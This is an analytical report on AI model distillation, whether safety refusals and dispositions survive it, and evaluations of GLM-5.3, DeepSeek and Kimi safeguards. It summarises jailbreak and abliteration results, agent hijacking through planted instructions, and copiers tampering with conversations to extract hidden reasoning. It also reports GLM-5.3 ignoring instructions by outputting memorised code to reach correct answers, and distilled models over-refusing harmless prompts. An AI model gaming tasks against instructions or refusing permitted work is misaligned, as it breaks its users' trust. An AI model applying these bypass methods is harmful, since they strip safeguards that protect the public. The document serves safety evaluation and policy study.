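Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article also reports an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could almost double without distillation. The new defences come close to a natural experiment, since Chinese models should soon fall further behind if Khan is right.

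They may be doing so already. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at around the same time, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips, so the cause is hard to identify.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let a company surpass its teacher. If ByteDance keeps pace with rivals that still distil, that would support the sceptics, but only weakly, because ByteDance is also far larger than start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu.

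A controlled experiment would give a much clearer answer. Researchers would train three copies of one strong base model with the same computing power and reinforcement learning. One copy would also train on Claude's answers, another on the same number of answers from open-weight models, and a third on answers written by earlier versions of the model. They would then keep training the second and third copies until they matched the first on new tests, including tests on subjects absent from Claude's answers.

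The extra computing power the other copies needed to catch up would measure how much Claude's answers contributed. If they needed 10% more, distillation from Claude would be a supplement. If they needed ten times as much, or never caught up, the agencies would be right to call it "core". The copy trained on open-weight models matters because a laboratory cut off from Claude could still use those models with permission. Any laboratory accused of distilling Claude could presumably run this experiment with data it already has. Anthropic could also run it, at least on smaller models, by training an open-weight base model on Claude's answers.

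## Whether refusals and values pass from teacher to student

The industry claims that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safety. "Safety" here could mean the filters around the model, its trained refusals, or broader dispositions such as honesty and caution, and experimental results differ among the three.

Deployment safeguards do not pass to the student, because they are part of the provider's service. They can still affect the student, because they determine which answers the copier can collect. If a filter blocks every answer about growing a pathogen, the copier has no such answers to train on. The student could also learn to refuse if the service returns a stock message such as "I can't help with that" and the copier forgets to delete it from the training data.

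A student can learn the refusals trained into its teacher only if the copier leaves some in the training examples. Many students start with refusals that their own developers trained into them. Distillation can therefore add the teacher's refusals or weaken the student's own.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Researchers knew before the current dispute that further training can make a model less likely to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two common sets of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows how many responses got a 5.

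| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The answers in Alpaca came from GPT-3.5, so half of this experiment was a small distillation. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may have overwritten the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful may conflict with keeping it harmless. Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 the rate was still 22.1%.

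*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with distillation in three pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, a larger model taught a smaller one from the same family, and both already had safety training. All the training used harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset. In ordinary fine-tuning, the students learned from Dolly's own answers. In distillation, they also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests on two standard tests.

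| Student | Test | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

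Every student became more compliant, even though its teacher had safety training. But in three of the six comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly more damage than distillation. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on harmless data, whoever wrote it.

The results also depend on formatting. The figures above are for training text that included the special markers separating the user's words from the chatbot's. When Budathoki and colleagues left the markers out, the Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate after distillation was 19.2% instead of 51.4%. A copier's choice of format could therefore weaken a student's refusals a lot or a little, even if the copier never considered safety.

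Distillation doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as teachers and fine-tuned a copy of each on its teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The Llama student complied with 2 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1 for its teacher, and the Qwen student complied with 6, compared with 4. The refusals probably survived because the students had little to learn from answers they would have written anyway.

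The experiment in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) is closer to what companies complain about, because the researchers saw only the teacher's text. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, at a cost of about $12. The student then gave unsafe responses to 86% of 50 dangerous requests, such as one for a fake prescription, compared with 46% before the training.

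Meditron, the teacher, gave unsafe responses to 66% of the requests, so it had little safety to pass on. Jahan and Sun nonetheless present the student as a copy that lost its teacher's safety. The student's loss of so many of its own refusals is more informative.

Even DeepSeek's openly documented distillations seem to have made some models less safe. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation. In four of them, harmful replies rose most on questions about spreading violence and pornography.

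### Distilling refusals on purpose

A copier who wanted a safe student could ask the teacher harmful questions and train on its refusals, but this is harder than it sounds. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all meant to elicit harmful responses, and trained three open-weight models on its answers. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data.

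| Model | Unsafe responses before | Unsafe responses after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The teacher gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts, so all three students moved away from the behaviour they were supposed to copy. The change for Llama was too small to be statistically significant, but the other two changes persisted when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training.

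The paper attributes the damage partly to the training data. About 57% of o1-mini's responses were simple refusals, but a third were "boundary" cases, where it carefully discussed a sensitive subject without saying anything harmful. A small student may learn from these to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. Removing the boundary cases reduced or reversed the damage, and two of the students ended up safer than they began. The students still lost some ability in mathematics.

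Reasoning traces can cause a similar problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) investigated why a student model fine-tuned on distilled safety reasoning kept giving harmful responses. A key cause was that some of the traces included hesitation over whether to meet a harmful request. Safety filters had trouble detecting this hesitation because it was not harmful in itself.

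Refusals pass on more reliably when the student writes its own text and the teacher corrects it token by token. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher. Its developers had built safety into pre-training by rewriting harmful web pages as safer text, educational articles or refusals. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same design with ordinary pre-training. After the safety training, the researchers fine-tuned every model on school mathematics problems to test whether the safety would last. The table shows average compliance with harmful requests across four tests.

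| Model | Before the mathematics training | After the mathematics training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeLM, with ordinary safety training added | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student with ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student that wrote its own text and had the teacher correct it | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The student trained on the teacher's text looked almost perfectly safe at first, but became less safe after further training on mathematics. A test run immediately after distillation would have missed this decline. Both distilled students also trained on ordinary safety data, so the teacher's influence doesn't fully explain their low initial rates of unsafe responses.

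The correction method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. After the mathematics training, Llama-3-8B complied with 11.9% of harmful requests if SafeLM had corrected it, compared with 16.7% if it had received only ordinary safety training. The advantage disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful.

A student can learn its teacher's refusals without also learning its faults. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student, which also learned from corrections to its own text, did not become over-cautious.

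These correction methods require the teacher's probabilities, so someone copying a closed model through its API generally has to train on text instead. That method performed worst in Shang and colleagues' comparison.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model may pick up some of its teacher's character even if the copier deletes every refusal. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect and called it subliminal learning. They had a teacher with a particular trait write sequences of numbers unrelated to it, and a student fine-tuned on the numbers acquired the trait. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports that the traits that passed included preferences and misaligned behaviour, but that they passed reliably mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model.

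*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Researchers can often strengthen a trait by shifting a model's hidden state in a certain direction. If they shift a teacher's hidden state in a direction that makes it like owls, this also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers can predict them better by shifting its own hidden state in the same direction, so it comes to like owls too. This works well only if the direction affects number-writing in the same way in both models, and much of that effect is specific to each model. The explanation also predicts that a trait researchers can't strengthen this way won't pass to a student, and the paper found this for some traits, including a liking for raccoons.

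Subliminal learning is imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, using teachers and students with the same base model. The students' preferences for items similar to the teacher's preferred item also rose, often by more than their preference for that item itself.

A weakened tendency to refuse can pass from teacher to student in the same way. König and colleagues found the direction in each teacher's hidden states that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and suppressed refusals by pushing the hidden states in the opposite direction. They then took an unaltered copy of the same model as the student and trained it on the suppressed teacher's answers to harmless prompts. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

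| Strength of the push | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

They measure how much of the damage passed on with a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − unaltered teacher's rate)

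The control student is the one taught by the unaltered teacher. For Qwen at the strongest push, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. The Llama student changed little until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, then showed a quarter to a third of the damage. At the strongest push, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, so the last Llama figure is less reliable than the others.

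Claude and Kimi presumably have different base models. If subliminal learning worked only between models with the same base, Moonshot could train Kimi on Claude's answers without passing on much of Claude's character, good or bad.

### Dispositions can cross between model families

Tang and Yen's own experiment suggests that the barrier between families is weaker than this. They made two altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to risk harming people to reach a goal and the other less willing. Both answered science and mathematics questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, so that the students would learn from the same questions and equally correct answers.

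They then tested the students on ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harm.

| Student | Taught by the harm-accepting version | Taught by the original | Taught by the harm-avoiding version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 46% | 59% |
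| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 45% | 52% |

Granite is an IBM model, so its result is the better evidence of transfer between families. A third student, from the French company Mistral, gave similar results. However, when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and the three Granite students hardly differed. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench showed no consistent pattern with any teacher. A student can therefore become more cautious about people's safety in its decisions without becoming more likely to refuse a harmful request.

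Cleaning the data removes only part of the effect. Tang and Yen found the positions in each answer where the two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens. These made up about 2% of the text, and most were ordinary words or formatting. Excluding them from training reduced the gap between the two students from 23 percentage points to 10 for Granite, and from 28 to 20 for Qwen. Having a third model paraphrase all the answers did not eliminate the gap either. A laboratory that cleans Claude's reasoning traces before training on them may therefore still pass some of Claude's dispositions to its own model without knowing it.

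The students also differed after later safety training. Tang and Yen used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. This raised harm avoidance to 73% in the Granite student taught by the original model and to 66% in the one taught by the harm-accepting version. Ordinary fine-tuning on a safety dataset backfired, as it had for Zhang and colleagues. The second student's compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 7% to 61%.

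It's not clear how much of this would apply to a real copy, because Tang and Yen altered their teachers to be unlike each other, whereas a copier's teacher and student may already have fairly similar dispositions. Caution also had a drawback, as students of the harm-avoiding teacher were more reluctant to pursue their objective even when only property was at risk.

The evidence on honesty is thinner. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models protected private information better, leaking it in 50% of cases under one kind of attack, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. But they refused 32% of harmless prompts in a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. When asked about events after their training data ended, the distilled models declined to answer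 only 8% of the time. Answering questions they can't know the answer to is not very honest, but this result doesn't show whether they learned to do so from their teacher.

### Abilities that the teacher doesn't show

A model may also have abilities that it never displays. For example, it may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuse to. Some developers use "unlearning", which is training meant to remove a dangerous ability rather than just make the model refuse to use it. Unlearning usually only hides the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

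Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden abilities pass to a student in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used unlearning to suppress its Korean. They trained a student with random starting weights to match the suppressed model's output probabilities, then fine-tuned both models on Korean to see how quickly the language returned.

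The ability to use Korean returned quickly in the suppressed model and much more slowly in the student. In some cases the student was almost as slow as a model that had never seen any Korean. The same thing happened when Lee and colleagues suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract. The students had matched their teachers' behaviour without acquiring the suppressed abilities.

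The student's starting point was crucial to the result. Lee and colleagues also trained the original bilingual model to imitate an English-only model. The two models' outputs became nearly indistinguishable, but the bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly because its Korean ability had remained in the weights.

Lee and colleagues propose using this as a safety measure. A developer that plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could apply unlearning first, so that the cheaper model never gets the dangerous ability. Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing power, so they also tried adding noise to the suppressed model's weights and repairing the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method matched the protection of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing power. In a more realistic test, with a 2-billion-parameter model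 and hazardous knowledge of biology and cyber operations, it slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about 5%.

Shang and colleagues got a promising result with a student that already had hazardous biology knowledge. Its teacher lacked that knowledge because developers had removed it from the pre-training data. After distillation, the student scored 31.3% on a test of the knowledge. Further training on mathematics raised its score to 32.0%, while the score of a model treated with ordinary unlearning rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. But training on mathematics is a milder test than retraining on the suppressed material. When Lee and colleagues retrained their models that way, the student that had started with the suppressed ability relearned it fast.

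A thief who takes the weights therefore gets a model's hidden knowledge, whereas someone who distils harmless answers gets little of it. However, a laboratory such as Moonshot starts with a model trained on a huge amount of text rather than with random weights, and that text may include the same hazardous material. Distillation could then make the model better at reasoning about what it already knows, which would fit Anthropic's claim that distillation can increase dangerous capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about them.

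### What carries over

| Property | Kind of copying | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment safeguards | Any | No |
| Trained refusals | Taking the weights | Yes, but further training can remove them |
| Trained refusals | Distilling harmless answers | The teacher's refusals don't, and the student's own often weaken |
| Trained refusals | Distilling text that includes refusals | Unreliably; some students became less safe, and apparent gains can vanish after further training |
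| Trained refusals | Having the teacher correct the student's own text | Largely, but this needs the teacher's probabilities |
| Broader dispositions | Taking the weights | Yes, until someone trains the model further |
| Broader dispositions | Distillation between models with the same base | Often, in part, even through unrelated data |
| Broader dispositions | Distillation between model families | Sometimes, depending on the pair of models; evidence on honesty is thin |
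| Abilities the teacher hides | Taking the weights | Yes, and fine-tuning can bring them out |
| Abilities the teacher hides | Distilling harmless answers | Mostly not, though the student may have learned them elsewhere |
| Refusals, dispositions and hidden abilities | Extracting the last layer through queries | No; one layer is not a working model |

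## The safeguards found in models said to be copies

Most experiments on transfer used small student models whose training the researchers controlled. With a commercial model, outsiders can usually test only the finished product and have to guess how its developer made it. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a useful case because its weights are public and several groups have tested it. Anthropic also accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude in the weeks before GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026.

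### A two-week delay

On 14 August Zhipu warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that no other Chinese laboratory is known to have publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons.

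Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the model's weights, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the screening or monitoring.

Zhipu released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it with almost no conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

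### What Anthropic found

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's tests of the model and concludes that Zhipu released it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".

The tests measured what GLM-5.3 could do and what it would refuse to do. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model tries to write exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a system) for known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, did so in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

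Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a more realistic test. A researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

GLM-5.3 trails the best American models, though. Zhipu's own ExploitBench scores, which give credit for partial progress, are 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, note that nobody has independently verified Zhipu's results. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic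 said its findings broadly matched CAISI's.

Anthropic then tested whether the model would help with a harmful cyber request.

| What the testers did | How often GLM-5.3 went along | What an attacker would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made the request directly | It refused | An ordinary prompt |
| Presented the request as authorised security work | 64% | An ordinary prompt |
| Interfered with the model's reasoning | 92% | Control over the reasoning text |
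| Altered the weights to suppress refusals | 100% | The weights |

The 64% figure is the best indication of how well Zhipu trained the model, because this method uses only words. The 100% figure mostly reflects the release of the weights. Anthropic says the same attacks failed against its "safeguarded" Claude models, but users can't try the last method on Claude because they can't alter its weights.

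GLM-5.3 was trained to refuse harmful requests. Before anyone altered it, it refused them about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic then altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals, an approach known as "abliteration". Kumari reports that the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while the model's general scientific ability stayed much the same. Tom's Hardware reports refusal rates of 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash, which may be averages or results from a different set.

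Anthropic put the computing cost of removing the refusals at about $4,400. Most people wouldn't have to pay that, because several developers released altered versions within days of the launch. Running the full model is a bigger obstacle, because its 753 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, take up about 750 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone.

### Refusing the request but doing the work

A month later, the security company Irregular got a seemingly contradictory result. GLM-5.3 refused none of the thirteen simulated cyberattacks Irregular asked it to carry out, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model completed three at least once. In separate tests, leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 scenarios and 12 of 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

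A model that refuses over 90% of harmful requests can still behave like this if it reacts mainly to their wording. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found this pattern in GLM-5.3's predecessor. CAISI first sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

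CAISI then gave the model 10 exploit-writing tasks without an openly malicious purpose. Each could run to 300 messages, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Security researchers do the same work to find flaws and get them fixed, so a model that refused all of it would be of little use to them. A company that controls access to its model can check who is asking, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights.

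Trained refusals did not stop two American models from writing exploits in CAISI's capability tests either. CAISI turned off the filters around Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 but left their trained refusals in place, and the models still scored 57% and 38% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. The public therefore depends heavily on the filters for protection.

This complicates CAISI's comparison of safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. It warns that Zhipu's API might give different results. The comparison is a fair way to judge how dangerous each release is, but it provides little evidence about whether GLM-5.2's refusals are weaker than Claude's.

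### DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek tested a different kind of safety, resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Attackers got DeepSeek's V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. By contrast, CAISI never hijacked GLM-5.2 with publicly available attacks in its July 2026 tests, though attacks it developed itself worked better on GLM-5.2 than on the closed American models.

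Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI took part in the main test of a Kimi model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. However, the model was less capable than the best American ones.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
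| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it liked | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The two institutes ran the American models with their filters off, so this test can't show whether Kimi's trained refusals are weaker than those of the American models.

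CAISI did not report on misuse safeguards in its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It did find that the model agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

CAISI has also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a slightly shorter lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks alone. Weak safeguards matter more as this gap narrows, because defenders have less time to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that can find them.

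### Did distillation weaken the safeguards?

Several other causes could have produced much the same results even if Zhipu had never sent Claude a request, so these tests do not show that distillation copied Claude's abilities without its safety.

Open release alone explains much of the weakness in these models' safeguards. Meta's Llama 2 is not among the models alleged to be distilled, yet Qi and colleagues weakened its refusals by training it on harmless data. CAISI likewise treats the removal of refusals as a weakness of open-weight models in general. GLM-5.3's loss of nearly all its refusals after it was altered is therefore not evidence of distillation.

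The developer's own choices also matter. American agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Zhipu of distilling American models, but Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models did. CAISI tested them months apart, however. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, though still much more often than the American ones. Zhipu may have put more work into safety training than its rivals, for example, or started from better data.

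National rules can't easily explain these differences, since the companies work in the same country. They could explain some of the gap between Chinese and American models, if Chinese developers concentrate on what their own government cares about. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers fit this idea, because its agreement with party positions was nearly four times as high in Chinese as in English, a pattern it probably didn't learn from Claude or GPT. But this is only weak evidence about safeguards against cyberattacks, which are a different subject from political content.

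Some unsafe behaviour may come from reinforcement learning. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Irregular warned that rewarding such answers in training could teach a model to break instructions. This could happen with any developer's models if their answers are scored only on whether they are correct, with or without a teacher model.

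The two GLM models allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, and the model card *GLM-5.3* says that GLM-5.3 has the same base and gets all its improvements from later training. If training on Claude's answers between the two releases had removed refusals, GLM-5.3 should refuse less often than GLM-5.2. There is no clear sign that it does. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious requests, and GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of Anthropic's.

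This is weak evidence, because the two sets of requests were different. Distilled answers may also have gone into GLM-5.2, and Zhipu may have repaired any damage when it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. But the evidence still counts against the claim that a distilled model never refuses.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the most obvious control, since its weights are open for anyone to alter but nobody in this dispute says that OpenAI copied it from a rival. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 comparison of American models with DeepSeek, but its finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as easy to mislead is relative to a group that also included closed models. Comparing DeepSeek directly with gpt-oss would at least hold open release constant.

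Testers could also run GLM-5.3 both through Zhipu's API and from the downloaded weights. If the two are supposed to be the same model, any difference in harmful responses would come mainly from the protections Zhipu adds to the API. A large difference would mean that anyone running the downloaded weights avoids most of the safeguards.

To compare trained refusals fairly, CAISI could send its 30 malicious requests to GLM-5.3, gpt-oss and the unfiltered version of Claude it already had for its capability tests. All three models would be running without filters, so if gpt-oss and Claude refused the requests and GLM-5.3 didn't, open release could not be the reason. The cause could still be Zhipu's safety training or its data.

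Isolating the effect of distillation on safeguards would require comparing two copies of the same base model, given the same safety training, with only one also trained on Claude's answers. Zhipu could do this with the base model it used for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. So far, the evidence from released models supports the claim that open release makes safeguards easy to remove, but provides almost no support for the claim that distillation weakened them.

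### What stolen weights would carry

Someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 would be in much the same position as someone who downloads GLM-5.3. They would have a model that still refuses some requests, but without the filters. Claude withstood Anthropic's tests partly because outsiders can't alter its weights, and a theft would remove that protection.

The refusals would probably last only as long as the thief wanted them to. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days, and a group able to steal a closed model should be able to do the same. Removing refusals from a larger model might cost more than $4,400, but still only a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model.

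The thief would also get a more capable model than Zhipu has built, whether or not Zhipu used distillation. In Zhipu's own six-hour test, Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-development tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

Fewer people might be able to misuse a stolen model, though, because a thief has reasons to keep it private. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month. Defenders can download it too, and researchers can test it and warn others about what it does. They couldn't do this with a stolen model that was kept private, and they might not know that the thief had it.

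If a developer keeps an ability out of a model from the start, a stolen copy will lack it too. This is hard to do with cyberattack abilities, which draw on the same skills as ordinary programming. Zhipu says that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up the training that also improved the model's coding.

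## What developers can do to prevent distillation, and what it costs

To distil a closed model, a copier needs accounts with the provider, responses worth training on, and a student model that improves when trained on them. The provider can interfere with any of these, or check the student model afterwards for evidence of distillation. Most of these measures also affect customers who aren't copying the model.

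| What the copier has to do | Measures that get in the way |
| --- | --- |
| Open accounts and keep them | Identity checks, regional limits, usage caps, linking and banning related accounts |
| Collect the model's reasoning | Hiding or summarising it, tying it to one conversation or account, filtering requests for it |
| Improve a student with the responses | Altering the responses so that a student learns less from them |
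| Release the student undetected | Watermarks and fingerprints that persist in the student |

### Refusing and banning customers

A provider can simply refuse to sell. Anthropic's ban on selling Claude in China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

A developer can also cut off a competitor it has identified. In August 2025 Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related questions. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify.

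Neither measure works unless the provider knows who the customer is. Identity checks make false accounts harder to open, though resellers have got accounts past them. Limits on each account don't help much either. In the campaign Anthropic described in its June letter, accounts averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, and a busy programmer could easily send more. In the campaign OpenAI reported, users sent about four requests each during the spike in July. A cap low enough to stop either campaign would also stop many ordinary customers.

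Providers therefore look for similarities between accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* mentions wording, payment methods and request timing as signs that accounts belong to one campaign. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites both Google and Anthropic for such system-wide measures, which include rate limits, monitoring for coordinated activity and enforcing the terms of service.

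How quickly providers detect a campaign also matters. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, judged from public reports that providers probably detected campaigns only in hindsight. A month later Anthropic said it had banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. At the rate Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July, two hours is still enough for about 72,000 exchanges.

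### Hiding the reasoning and tying it down

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities since Carlini and colleagues' attack. Hiding the full traces should make copying harder, but a summary detailed enough to help customers also gives copiers some information.

Providers also have to protect the reasoning they hide. An application built on Claude sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, including an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning called a thinking block. Claude needs this record to continue its work. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, copiers commonly altered earlier parts of a conversation to extract the reasoning.

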